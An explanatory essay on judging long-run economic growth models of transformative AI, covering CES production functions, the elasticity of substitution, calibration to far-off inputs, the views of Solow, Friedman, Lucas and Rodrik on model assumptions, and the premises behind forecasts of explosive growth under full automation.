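# How to evaluate long-run economic models of transformative AI when their inputs lie far from present data

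## The models, their inputs and the growth they predict

A growth model is a small set of equations that links what an economy produces to the machines, people and knowledge it uses. Economists use these models to explain why economies grow and how fast they can keep growing. Some have recently applied them to transformative AI, meaning AI that can do most or all of the work people now do, with effects at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. Their predictions range from almost no change in growth to growth without limit. Much of that range comes from the values modellers put into the equations, some of which no economy has ever had. Judging the models therefore requires knowing how each value affects the growth they predict.

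### Output and what produces it

Output is the value of all the goods and services an economy produces in a year. The usual measure is gross domestic product (GDP) for a country and gross world product for the world. Capital means buildings, machines, vehicles and computers, and labour means the work people do. A production function, written Y = F(K, L), gives the output Y for any quantities of capital K and labour L.

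*Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), a guide to these models, sets out the usual assumptions. Doubling both inputs, capital and labor, doubles output, since a second earth with its own machines and workers would presumably produce as much as the first. Adding more of one input while the other stays fixed raises output by less and less. Each unit of an input earns what one more unit would add to output, and these payments add up to total output. In the developed world, about a third of output has gone to the owners of capital and the rest to workers, and these shares have stayed roughly constant.

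The most important difference between capital and labour here is that people can turn part of this year's output into machines but cannot use it to enlarge the human workforce in the same way. This makes capital an accumulable input.

Output can also grow when neither input does. Economists calculate growth in total factor productivity (TFP) as the remainder after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour from output growth. Suppose output grows 3 percent in a year, capital 3 percent and labour 1.5 percent. Weighted by their shares of income, one third for capital and two thirds for labour, the inputs account for 2 percentage points of output growth, and the remaining 1 percentage point is TFP growth. This remainder includes the effect of better technology, but also the effect of anything else that the statistics on capital and labour miss, such as a better match of people to jobs.

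*The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) attributes 1.3 percentage points of the 2 percent yearly growth in US output per person since the 1950s to TFP, 0.5 points to better education and 0.2 points to a rising share of people in work. TFP growth in private business has slowed, from an average of 1.1 percent a year between 1990 and 2003 to 0.6 percent between 2003 and 2022.

### How easily machines replace people

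The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If the price of machines falls by 1 percent relative to wages, and firms respond by using 2 percent more machines per worker, the elasticity is two. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because people buy them in equal numbers whatever their relative price. Perfect substitutes have an infinite elasticity, and buyers take only the cheaper one. An elasticity of one is the threshold below which each input is essential and an input that becomes plentiful earns a smaller share of income. For example, as food became abundant, people spent a smaller share of their income on it.

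The most common production function holds this elasticity constant, hence its name, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution or CES function. For capital and labour it reads

$$Y = \left[a\,(AK)^{\rho} + (1-a)\,(BL)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\varepsilon-1}{\varepsilon}$$

Here ε is the elasticity, and *a*, which lies between zero and one, sets the weight of capital. *A* and *B* measure the productivity of a unit of capital and a unit of labour. If both rise by 1 percent, output also rises by 1 percent, which appears in the national accounts as TFP growth. When ε equals one, ρ is zero and the formula takes a limiting form called Cobb-Douglas, in which each input's share of income is fixed whatever its quantity.

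Predicted output depends heavily on the elasticity ε. Suppose capital initially earns a third of income, and the stock of machines grows a thousandfold while the workforce and technology stay the same. If ε is 0.5, output rises by just under 50 percent, and adding more machines would never push the increase above 50 percent. If ε is 1, output rises tenfold, and if ε is 2, it rises about 126-fold.

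Economies today appear to be at or below the dividing line, an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of one. Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025) took this range from the empirical literature in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. On that reading, labour is the bottleneck. Korinek (2024) pointed out in *The Economics of Transformative AI* that land was the scarce input before industrialisation, when the population grew until it reached the number the land could feed.

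Many models of AI divide production into tasks. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) treats a task as a type of work, such as reviewing contracts. Machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task, because either can carry out a given review. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is only 0.5, because extra contract reviews are a poor replacement for missing deliveries. Automation in such a model means that machines take over tasks from people. Machines can therefore replace people perfectly in one task but poorly in the economy as a whole, so a reader needs to know which elasticity an economist is quoting.

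### Two percent a year

Growth models have to reproduce one large fact, the steady growth of output per person. In the United States, output per person has grown at about 2 percent a year for some 150 years. Some decades were faster and some slower, but Jones found that a straight line on a logarithmic scale fits the whole period remarkably well. Trammell and Korinek give about the same pace for the developed world since the Industrial Revolution. Steady growth per person and the steady division of income between capital and labour are among the "Kaldor facts", named after the economist who described them in 1957.

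The standard explanation relies on the *B* in the formula above. With an elasticity at or below one, adding machines alone cannot keep output per person growing at a steady rate, because each added machine leaves fewer workers per machine. But if better technology makes each worker 2 percent more effective every year, the effective workforce keeps growing. Saving then lets the capital stock keep pace, output per person rises by 2 percent a year, and the shares of income stay constant.

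Total output grows faster than output per person wherever the population is growing. US GDP has risen by about 3 percent a year since 1947 and productivity by about 2 percent, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. The International Monetary Fund expected the world economy to grow by 3.1 percent in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

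Explosive growth means growth of world output above 30 percent a year, about ten times the recent rate. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), which follows an earlier definition by the researcher Tom Davidson, also requires output to exceed its previous peak by 30 percent, so a rebound from a war or a collapse does not count. A steady 30 percent would qualify, and so would a growth rate that keeps rising, which some models generate. Neither path is physically possible forever, as Trammell and Korinek note, so the equations can at most describe the years before land, energy or some other limit constrains growth.

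Growth compounds, so small differences in growth rates become very large differences in wealth over time. An economy that grows at an annual rate *g* for *T* years ends at (1 + *g*)^*T* times its starting size.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 times | 17 times |
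| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 times | about 2,600 times |

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) argue that growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They recommend running this arithmetic backwards, by first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate. Doubling income in that time sounds like a lot, but it takes only 4.7 percent growth a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would multiply today's income by ten in 15 years and by a hundred in 30, though the rate may sound like no more than a strong boom. The required rate rises if faster growth is delayed. For example, if growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling income within the original 15 takes about 6.1 percent a year for the remaining ten.

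The same arithmetic shows how a technology can raise output once, after which growth returns to its old rate, or raise the growth rate itself. A 2023 projection by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, summarised in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), combines the two effects. It assumes that AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and that cognitive work makes up 60 percent of the economy, which raises output by 18 percent. Spread over ten years, this adds about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth, which then returns to its old rate. The projection also assumes that faster innovation adds one point a year indefinitely. The one-time gain adds more to output over the first ten years, but faster innovation adds much more over fifty.

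### Measured, extrapolated and far-off inputs

To calculate a growth rate from a model, an economist has to assign values to its inputs. Choosing values that make the model reproduce selected facts is called calibration, and it is only as good as the facts available.

Some inputs, such as capital's share of income, can be measured now, though papers still use different values. Trammell and Korinek use 33 percent for capital, while Korinek and colleagues start from 60 percent for labour, which implies 40 percent for capital. The elasticity across tasks is harder to measure. The value of 0.5 comes from an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and other studies have found values above and below one. A model's behaviour changes most in that range, as the calculation with a thousandfold increase in machines showed.

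Other inputs, chiefly the pace of automation, come from extending a trend. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a draft whose numbers they mark as preliminary, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimated that the task-level productivity of capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. A modeller can project that gap forward to get a path for the gains from automating more tasks. Other modellers start from trends in computing. Korinek reported at the end of 2024 that the computation used to train leading AI systems had grown fourfold a year for 15 years, and that better algorithms multiplied its effect by a further 2.5 each year, for a combined factor of ten. Such trends can break, but modellers can check them against past data and against each new year's data.

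The last group of inputs has no historical record, because no economy has reached the point where no task needs a person. A modeller who wants to know what happens there has to assume it, either by raising ε above one in the CES formula or, in a model of tasks, by choosing the date at which machines can do the last task. These are far-off inputs, meaning assumptions or parameter values outside the range of anything yet observed. Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth plausible, but they write that predicting it requires extrapolating economic models "beyond their empirically validated domains", and they give this as a reason against high confidence in their own estimate.

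Korinek and Donghyun Suh simulated an economy in which automation continues at its past gradual pace and economies in which it becomes complete after 5 or 20 years. Korinek reports that in the gradual case, output grows steadily and wages rise with it. With complete automation, output grows more than tenfold within the 20 simulated years, while wages collapse. The difference comes from one input, the assumed extent and speed of automation, and there are no data on complete automation.

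A variable can start as an extrapolated input and become a far-off one. Machines have been taking over tasks since the Industrial Revolution, so a forecast that they will take over a few percent more stays close to experience. A forecast that they will take over 100 percent describes an economy in which human labour is no longer a bottleneck, and the relations that economists estimated under partial automation may no longer hold there. A measured value can also change during the simulation. In the most extreme case that Korinek and colleagues consider, labour's share of income drops from 60 to 45 percent by 2030.

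### From a tenth of a point to thirty points

Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from about 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). If growth would otherwise be 2 percent a year, an economy would be 1.2 times its present size after ten years under the lowest forecast and 16 times its present size under the highest.

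*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), a calculation for the United States, is near the bottom of the range. Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise TFP by no more than 0.66 percent in total over ten years, about a tenth of the TFP growth that US business has recently had without AI. Including extra investment, he estimates a GDP gain of 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade, or 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year. GATE, a model built at the research organisation Epoch AI, is at the top, with world output growing by 30 percent a year by 2035.

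Twelve of the fourteen forecasts that Cunningham collected lie near the low end of this range, below 3 points. Economists at the OECD expected 0.25 to 0.6 points for US TFP. Goldman Sachs expected about 1.5 for US labour productivity once adoption is widespread, and the projection by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek works out at 2.8. The next highest forecast is 18, from Korinek and Suh, followed by GATE's. Both come from models in which machines eventually do essentially all work.

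The numbers do not all measure the same thing. Some are for TFP, some for output per worker, some for GDP and one for world output, and GATE's 30 percent is the whole growth rate, not an addition to it. Several are also scenarios, which show what would follow from stated inputs but not how likely those inputs are. GATE produces its 30 percent on default settings, and its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that he does not predict such growth for the United States over the next ten years. Korinek and Suh likewise laid out possible paths. Reading the range as fourteen experts' best guesses would therefore overstate how far apart the experts are.

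Korinek and colleagues compare the main possibilities by running one model three times. In their modest case, which is close to Acemoglu's, US GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI. In the substantial case, which is in line with the bank and consultancy forecasts of 2023, it is 8.3 percent higher. In the extreme case, it is 32 percent higher and growing at 15 percent a year. They do not assign probabilities to the cases.

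Two camps hold the views at the ends of the range, and Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, saw no sign that they were converging. In one camp are economists who expect modest effects, of whom Acemoglu is the best known. Much of the profession agrees with them about the near future. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey that closed in February 2026, economists expected US GDP and TFP to stay close to their historical trends until 2030. The other camp, which includes researchers at Epoch AI, thinks explosive growth is plausible. Some people belong to neither camp. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, stressed the 150 years of steady growth but still called an acceleration "distinctly possible".

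The camps differ partly because their forecasts cover different periods. Acemoglu's estimate covers ten years, while Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth at about even by the end of the century. These two views are compatible. The conflict is sharpest over the 2030s, for which GATE's default settings and Acemoglu's calculation give incompatible predictions.

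## Which simplifying assumptions have to be realistic

Forecasts also differ because economists answer different questions. Some ask whether a conclusion follows from a model's inputs, others whether those inputs could come true, and others when that would happen. For example, one claim is that world output would grow by more than 30 percent a year if machines could do all work. Anyone who knows the mathematics can check the derivation, whatever they think of AI. Whether such machines are possible is mainly a question about technology, and when the growth would come also depends on how fast people build and adopt them. Someone can therefore accept the derivation and still expect no such growth for a century.

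In *The Great Inflection?* (Clancy and Besiroglu, 2023), the economist Matt Clancy and the researcher Tamay Besiroglu debated explosive growth, which by their definition has to last at least a decade. They separated the question of whether transformative AI will arrive from the question of whether it would cause explosive growth. Besiroglu gave AI that matches human abilities across the board about an 80 percent chance of arriving this century, and thought explosive growth 65 percent likely if AI automates the vast majority of tasks. Multiplying the two gives 52 percent, close to the even odds in his paper with Erdil. Clancy put explosive growth at only 10 to 20 percent, even with AI deployed throughout the economy. They disagreed about what the economy would do after AI arrives, so better forecasts of its arrival would not settle the disagreement.

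In September 2025 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation, held a conference on transformative AI at Stanford. The organisers asked the speakers to suspend disbelief, assume that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a data center" exists, and work out what follows for their own field. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek reprint this request in their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*. The organisers granted that both the date and the feasibility of such AI were uncertain. Tom Cunningham, the economist who collected the fourteen forecasts, reported that many of the economists there discussed existing AI instead.

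One chapter in the conference volume derives what happens to wages in the long run if computers can replicate human skills. Another estimates that 7.2 million American workers combine high exposure to AI with little capacity to adapt. That estimate is useful for policy now, but it cannot show how wages would change if AI could perform every job. Similarly, slow adoption of today's chatbots is evidence about when AI might transform the economy, but it is little evidence about what a transformed economy would look like. Conversely, a correct derivation is not evidence that its premise will come true.

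### Solow's crucial assumptions

A derivation is valid only for the simplified economy its equations describe. Its result applies to a real economy only if the simplifications are harmless, and economists have long disagreed about how to tell whether they are.

*A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (Solow, 1956) opens with the sentence "All theory depends on assumptions which are not quite true." Solow argues that theorists should choose simplifying assumptions to which the results are not very sensitive. He calls an assumption "crucial" if the conclusions do depend sensitively on it, and holds that crucial assumptions have to be reasonably realistic. If a crucial assumption is doubtful, the results are doubtful too.

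Solow was criticising a model by Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, in which steady growth is balanced on a knife-edge. In their model, each unit of output takes a fixed amount of capital and a fixed amount of labour. Suppose people save 12 percent of output and a unit of yearly output takes four units of capital. The capital stock can then grow by 3 percent a year. If the labour force also grows by 3 percent, everyone has work. If it grows by 4 percent, unemployment rises year after year, and if it grows by 2 percent, more and more machines stand idle. Solow kept the other assumptions but let firms substitute capital for labour. With a Cobb-Douglas function, whose elasticity of substitution is one, the knife-edge disappears because capital and output eventually grow at the same rate as the labour force, whatever that rate is.

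Solow also worked through a case with an elasticity of two:

$$Y = \left(c\sqrt{K} + \sqrt{L}\right)^2$$

Here *c* measures the productivity of capital. Machines in this economy can produce without any labour, since setting *L* to zero leaves an output of *c*² per unit of capital. If people save a fraction *s* of output and the labour force grows at rate *n*, capital outgrows labour forever when *sc*² exceeds *n*, and output per person rises without limit even though technology never improves. With saving of 20 percent and labour force growth of 1 percent, this happens if a machine working alone produces more than 5 percent of its value each year. If it produces less, output per person levels off.

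Elasticities of zero, one and two lead to three different conclusions about long-run growth in an otherwise identical economy. De La Grandville (2007) showed in *The 1956 contribution to economic growth theory by Robert Solow* that the elasticity has a threshold value. By Solow's standard, the elasticity is a crucial assumption, so any model of AI that relies on a value above one needs evidence for that value.

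An assumption can be crucial for one question and harmless for another. Solow's example was transport costs, which were a negligible complication in David Ricardo's theory of trade but vital to Johann Heinrich von Thünen's study of how farmers use land at different distances from a city.

Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, later applied the same standard to a newer group of models that assumed constant returns to capital, meaning that doubling capital alone doubles output. Solow called this a very nonrobust assumption and a poor basis for growth theory. If returns are slightly lower, growth from saving alone fades, and if they are slightly higher, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Models of full automation often have constant returns to capital too, but for a different reason. If machines can do every task and nothing else is scarce, a second set of machines should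 produce as much as the first. Economists who use these models therefore need to defend those two conditions.

### Friedman's falling ball

Three years before Solow's paper, Milton Friedman had argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. Information Transfer Economics' *Friedman's effective field theory* (2016) reprints his best-known illustration. In a vacuum, a body falls ½*gt*² feet in *t* seconds, where *g* is about 32 feet per second per second. Air pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch, where a vacuum has none, yet a compact ball dropped from a roof lands almost exactly when the formula predicts. Friedman thought it foolish to ask in the abstract whether 15 is close enough to zero, because the answer depends on what is falling and how far.

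The formula fails badly for a feather, and it also fails for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet. The formula predicts that the ball will cover the first 10,000 feet in 25 seconds and be falling at 800 feet per second by then, but air resistance stops it from gaining speed well before it reaches the ground. The air is thinner at that height than at the roof, so the assumption of a vacuum is more realistic there, but the longer fall gives the small force that the formula neglects time to matter.

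Friedman required more of a theory than good predictions. Its error has to be small compared with the error of rival theories, and a more accurate theory has to be worth its extra cost. An economist can apply this standard to a forecast for next year by comparing it with the outcome and with other forecasts, but can't yet do so for a model that predicts explosive growth in 2060. Checking that the model reproduces 20th-century growth is like dropping the ball from the roof, because it tests at short range a formula intended for long range.

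Friedman argued that good predictions make up for unrealistic assumptions. This defence loses its force when the predictions are about events decades away, because they cannot yet be checked. Economists who assume that human labour will remain essential face a similar problem, since all their evidence comes from an economy in which labour was essential. A modeller can derive nearer-term predictions from the same equations, but these help only if rival models disagree about them. Otherwise, economists can only examine the assumptions.

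### Critical assumptions and chameleons

The Harvard economist Dani Rodrik gave a practical version of Solow's standard in his 2015 book *Economics Rules*. In a passage quoted in a review published by the Cato Institute, he calls an assumption critical if changing it "in an arguably more realistic direction" would substantially change the conclusion. In one of his examples, a higher minimum wage reduces employment if employers have to take the going wage as given, but can increase it if a dominant employer can hold wages down. An economist should therefore check whether employers in the town or trade in question have that power, which matters much more than whether they are perfectly rational.

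Rodrik recommended checking a model's critical assumptions, mechanism, direct predictions and by-products. Economists can't yet test the direct predictions of a model of full automation, but they can partly check the rest. They can look at whether firms really move workers from automated tasks to the remaining ones, and whether the model correctly predicts wages or income shares before automation is complete.

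In *Second thoughts on economics rules* (2018), Rodrik added that economists rarely reject a model outright, because the social world changes. A model that works poorly now may be useful later, and even a model that works well now will fail in some other time or place. He also accepted his critics' point that whether an assumption is critical depends on the question. A growth model suited to explaining the past century can therefore be unsuitable for an economy without human labour.

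Paul Pfleiderer, a finance scholar at Stanford, was more worried about how other people use a model after its author publishes it. *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014) quotes his account. An economist, Q, shows that X follows from certain assumptions. Others shorten this to "Q shows that X", and soon people treat X as a plausible claim about the world. If a sceptic objects to the assumptions, defenders reply that all models are unrealistic, or that X stands until someone refutes it with data. Pfleiderer called such a model a chameleon because it changes from a thought experiment into a guide to policy without anyone checking it against reality.

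Forecasts of AI's effects can quickly become chameleons, meaning that people apply them to the real world without enough scrutiny of their assumptions. GATE's 30 percent is a scenario, but it appears in lists alongside economists' predictions. Low estimates can be misread too. A reader who remembers Acemoglu's 0.66 percent, but not that it covers only ten years, may take it for the most that AI could ever do.

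*Chameleon models in economics*, a reply to Pfleiderer, argues against screening models by their realism and recommends rigorous empirical tests wherever possible. That is sound advice for a model of inflation or unemployment, but there are no data to test the main prediction of a model of full automation. A crude reality check would also be a mistake here, because the assumption that no task needs a person is false today, and rejecting a model for that reason would rule out the case under study.

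It helps to separate a model's hypothesis from its simplifications. The hypothesis can be as strange as the modeller likes, as long as nobody mistakes it for a forecast, but the simplifications have to be reasonable in the world that the hypothesis describes. For example, if machines do all work, the modeller has to ask whether people would still save the same fraction of their income as they do today, when most of them live on wages.

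### Relations that change with the regime

The worry about saving is one case of a broader problem that Robert Lucas raised in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Governments at the time used large statistical models to choose policies. Economists estimated the models' parameters from past data, then used the same parameters to simulate new policies. Lucas objected that many parameters reflect people's decisions, which depend on what people expect. A new policy changes their expectations, so it can also change the parameters.

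Consumption was Lucas's simplest example. Suppose people spend 90 percent of what they consider their lasting income and ignore temporary changes. If half of the variation in incomes is temporary, an economist who compares spending with income will find that an extra dollar of income goes with 45 cents of extra spending. Now the government introduces a permanent tax cut. The estimate was accurate under the old policy, but it predicts 45 cents of extra spending per dollar of the tax cut, while people who know the cut is permanent will spend 90.

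Lucas accepted that the models forecast well in the short term, but pointed out that their long-term forecasts could still be useless if the parameters drift. Suppose the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 today and drifts at random, with a typical change of 0.05 a year. Reaching the threshold of one within a year would take a change ten times the typical size. Over 30 years, the typical change grows to about 0.27, so reaching the threshold would take a change less than twice the typical size. A forecaster who treats the elasticity as constant will therefore do well next year but may be badly wrong in 30 years.

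Applying Lucas's argument to AI takes some care because he was writing about changes in policy and mentioned technology only in a footnote, as a separate source of drift. But transformative AI would change people's decisions as well as production. Households might save differently if they expected their wages to collapse, and firms would choose different tasks to automate if machines became far cheaper. Parameters estimated under partial automation could shift for both reasons.

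Lucas modelled people's decisions directly, so that behaviour in the model changes with the regime. This helps with saving, which a modeller can derive from people's preferences and the return on capital, but it does not produce an elasticity for technology that nobody has built.

### Two functions that agree today

How much can go wrong when data from today's economy have to settle a question about a very different one? The CES function makes it possible to calculate the answer. Let capital's share of income be one third, and let capital, labour and output all start at 1. With an elasticity of one, and with an elasticity of 0.5, output is

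$$Y_1 = K^{1/3}L^{2/3}, \qquad Y_{0.5} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{3K}+\dfrac{2}{3L}}$$

Now let capital grow while labour stays at 1.

| Capital | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.032 | 1.031 | 1.001 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.43 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 4.64 | 1.49 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.50 | 6.7 |

The two functions' outputs differ greatly after a thousandfold increase in capital, but by only a tenth of a percent after a 10 percent increase.

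The reason is that both functions have the same slope at the starting point. There, 1 percent more capital adds a third of a percent to output, because capital's share is a third in both. The elasticity affects only how quickly that contribution shrinks. Near the starting point, with *L* at 1,

$$\ln Y \approx a\ln K + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a(1-a)\,\rho\,(\ln K)^2$$

where *a* is capital's share and ρ is 0 for an elasticity of one and −1 for an elasticity of 0.5. The second term is the whole difference between the functions. It grows with the square of ln *K*, so it is tiny for small changes in capital and large for big ones.

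Even the 5 percent gap that appears when capital doubles would be hard to detect in real data. If capital per worker grows by 3 percent a year, doubling takes 23 years, and the gap amounts to about 0.2 percentage points of growth a year. TFP growth is calculated as a remainder, so a slightly wrong elasticity would show up as slightly different TFP growth. Jones reported a slowdown in US business TFP growth that was more than twice as large as this annual gap.

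Income shares are more informative. When capital doubles, its share stays at a third with an elasticity of one and drops to a fifth with an elasticity of 0.5. Economists could easily tell the functions apart by this difference if technology stayed the same, but it changes. If new technology makes each worker twice as effective while capital doubles, output doubles and capital's share stays at a third under both functions. In the standard account of the past 150 years, capital and effective labour grew at roughly the same rate in this way. A century of data on such growth would not show which function is right. To estimate the elasticity, economists need cases in which capital and effective labour grew at different rates, and they have to separate the effect of substitution from that of new technology.

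### Do simplifications become less safe with distance?

Clancy argued against trusting growth models too far. He told Besiroglu that economists try to choose simplifications that do not determine the result, but the further they take a model from the setting it was designed for, the less sure they can be that every simplification is still harmless.

Solow noted that assuming constant returns to capital and labour amounts to assuming that no resource such as land is scarce. Suppose instead that land earns 5 percent of income, that its supply cannot grow, and that the elasticity of substitution between land and everything else is 0.5. If capital and effective labour both double, a model without land predicts that output doubles, when it would actually rise 1.9-fold, an error few economists would mind. If both grow a thousandfold, the model predicts a thousandfold rise in output, when the actual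 rise would be about 20-fold. The 5 percent share and the elasticity are illustrative, but the example shows how a reasonable simplification can determine the result when inputs grow far beyond present levels.

Some simplifications, however, become safer as capital grows. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is two, undercounting labour by about 10 percent initially shifts predicted output by nearly 7 percent. After a thousandfold increase in capital, labour earns only about 6 percent of income, and the same error shifts predicted output by 0.6 percent. Ignoring differences in schooling might therefore distort a forecast for 2030 more than one for a fully automated economy.

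Clancy's claim still holds because it is about the model as a whole. If a model has 20 simplifications, each with an independent 1 percent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 18 percent. If distance from present data raises each chance to 5 percent, the chance of at least one failure rises to 64 percent. That overall chance can rise even if a few simplifications become less likely to fail. Nobody knows the real chances, but one bad failure is enough to make a model with many simplifications misleading.

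Clancy's point is a reason for wider forecast ranges in both directions, not for lower forecasts. Leaving out land makes predicted growth too high, while keeping the elasticity at 0.5 when new technology has raised it above one makes predicted growth too low. Besiroglu could fairly reply that economists should weigh the case for explosive growth on its merits without waiting for watertight models.

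Distance here means how far a model's inputs lie from present data, not how many years ahead it forecasts. A 50-year forecast in which capital and effective labour keep growing at about the same rate stays close to past experience, while a five-year forecast in which machines take over most work moves outside that experience almost immediately.

### Finding the decisive assumptions

An assumption is decisive if changing it within a plausible range reverses the model's conclusion. To find such assumptions, a reader first has to state the conclusion precisely enough that it can be true or false. For example, "AI greatly increases output" is too vague, so the reader could instead write "a thousand times as many machines would make output at least five times as large."

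Next, the reader lists the inputs, including those implicit in the equations, such as constant returns or the absence of land. Each input needs a plausible range, which can start from published estimates but should be wider for an economy unlike today's. The reader then changes one input at a time and recalculates the result at the point where the conclusion applies. In the two-function example, a test with only twice as many machines would have made the elasticity look unimportant.

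The baseline in the following table is the function with an elasticity of one and a capital share of one third.

| Change from the baseline | Output with 1,000 times the machines | At least fivefold? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Yes |
| Capital share of 40 percent | 15.8 | Yes |
| Workforce 20 percent smaller | 8.6 | Yes |
| Capital share of 25 percent | 5.6 | Yes |
| Elasticity of 0.9 | 5.9 | Yes |
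| Elasticity of 0.9 and capital share of 25 percent | 3.6 | No |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 1.5 | No |

Of the inputs in the table, only the elasticity can reverse the conclusion on its own. The conclusion fails if the elasticity is below about 0.87, and published estimates lie on both sides of that value, so the conclusion depends on which estimate is right. At an elasticity of 0.5, capital's share would have to be about 80 percent for the conclusion to hold, far above any current measurement. More precise data on the size of the workforce would hardly affect the result.

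The table also shows why changing one input at a time is not enough. An elasticity of 0.9 or a capital share of 25 percent alone does not change the conclusion, but the two together reverse it. A careful reader therefore also varies the inputs in pairs, starting with those that came closest to reversing the result. Published models often have dozens of inputs, and a computer can try thousands of combinations, but it can vary only what the modeller has written into the equations. To test whether leaving out land matters, someone has to add land to the model and run it again.

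## Growth when machines can do all the work

The main argument that AI could cause explosive growth has five premises:

1. Output can buy more machines, but it cannot buy a larger human workforce.
2. AI and robots could replace people in every task.
3. Machines could then build more machines without human help.
4. People would reinvest enough of what the machines produce.
5. No other scarce input would hold back output in place of labour.

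If all five premises are true, machines produce output, the output pays for more machines, and no step has to wait for people. The premises do not imply a particular growth rate, which depends on how much the machines produce, what they cost and how much people save.

### Labour as the bottleneck

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) attributes the acceleration of growth before the late 19th century to a feedback loop. Higher output supported a larger population, more people had more ideas, and better ideas raised output again. The loop broke when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer, so higher output no longer led to more people. Davidson argues that AI systems able to replace people would restore the loop, because higher output could pay for more AI systems.

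One objection is that income is not limited by a shortage of workers. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), the Foundation for American Innovation's critique of Davidson's report and of Erdil and Besiroglu's paper, cites migrants from poor countries, whose wages close at least 40 percent of the gap with Americans' wages as soon as they move to the United States. Their skills are the same as before, so the gain must come largely from American technology and institutions. Erdil and Besiroglu grant that institutions may matter more than their models allow, which makes them less confident.

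But the migrants' wages are weak evidence against the argument. They show that an extra worker produces a lot in a country with good technology and institutions, and digital workers there would presumably benefit from both. The objection is stronger against the further claim that extra workers would keep improving the technology.

### Replacing people in every task

Full automation is a much stronger assumption than nearly full automation. In one model from Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), growth stays near 2 percent a year even as the automated share of tasks approaches 100 percent, provided it never reaches that level.

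Sceptics point out that the economy keeps creating new tasks, such as web development and data science, that nobody could have listed a century ago. Trammell and Korinek accept this and warn that counting only today's tasks can make full automation look closer than it is. But they argue that people have a finite set of physical and mental abilities, so machines that had all of them could do the new tasks too.

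People may also want a human therapist or nurse, however capable the machines are. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, treats this preference as adding to the computing needed to replace a person. An AI therapist that is available at any hour and knows the patient perfectly might make up for the missing human touch, but it could take an enormous amount of computing to do so. Restrepo also distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, while hospitality and crafts may be supplementary. The argument for explosive growth therefore needs machines that can do all the bottleneck work, but not necessarily the supplementary work.

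Machines able to do every job might be too expensive to use, but Trammell and Korinek show that they would not stay so forever. As an economy accumulates capital, wages rise while the return on ordinary equipment does not, so at some point a robot becomes the better investment. In their model this happens when

$$\frac{K}{L} > p\,\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

where *K*/*L* is capital per worker, *p* is the price of a robot that can do one person's work, and α is the share of income that equipment earns. Erdil and Besiroglu put the US capital stock at $70 trillion and the workforce at 165 million, or about $424,000 per worker. With α at one third, a robot that lasts as long as other equipment would be worth building at any price below about $850,000. That limit rises as capital per worker grows. The premise therefore requires only that such machines are possible at some finite cost, although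 the cost affects when they arrive.

Automation may also speed itself up. In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), accumulating data lets machines take over more tasks. Data or capital alone produces only finite growth, but together they make output infinite at a finite date, even if capital and labour start out as complements. This result depends on treating all tasks as alike, so that none is especially hard to automate.

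### From machines to a growth rate

Once machines do every task and nothing else is scarce, output is proportional to capital:

$$Y = AK$$

Here *A* is the output that one unit of capital produces in a year. Trammell and Korinek describe it as the number of machines that a machine can build per year. If people save a fraction *s* of output, and a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year, capital grows by *sY* − δ*K*. Dividing by *K* gives the growth rate of capital, which is also the growth rate of output if *A* is constant:

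$$g = sA - \delta$$

Suppose people save 20 percent of output, capital is worth 2.5 years of output, and 5 percent of it wears out each year. One unit of capital then produces 0.4 units of output a year, and growth is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 percent a year. The world economy already grows that fast, so under these assumptions full automation would not accelerate it.

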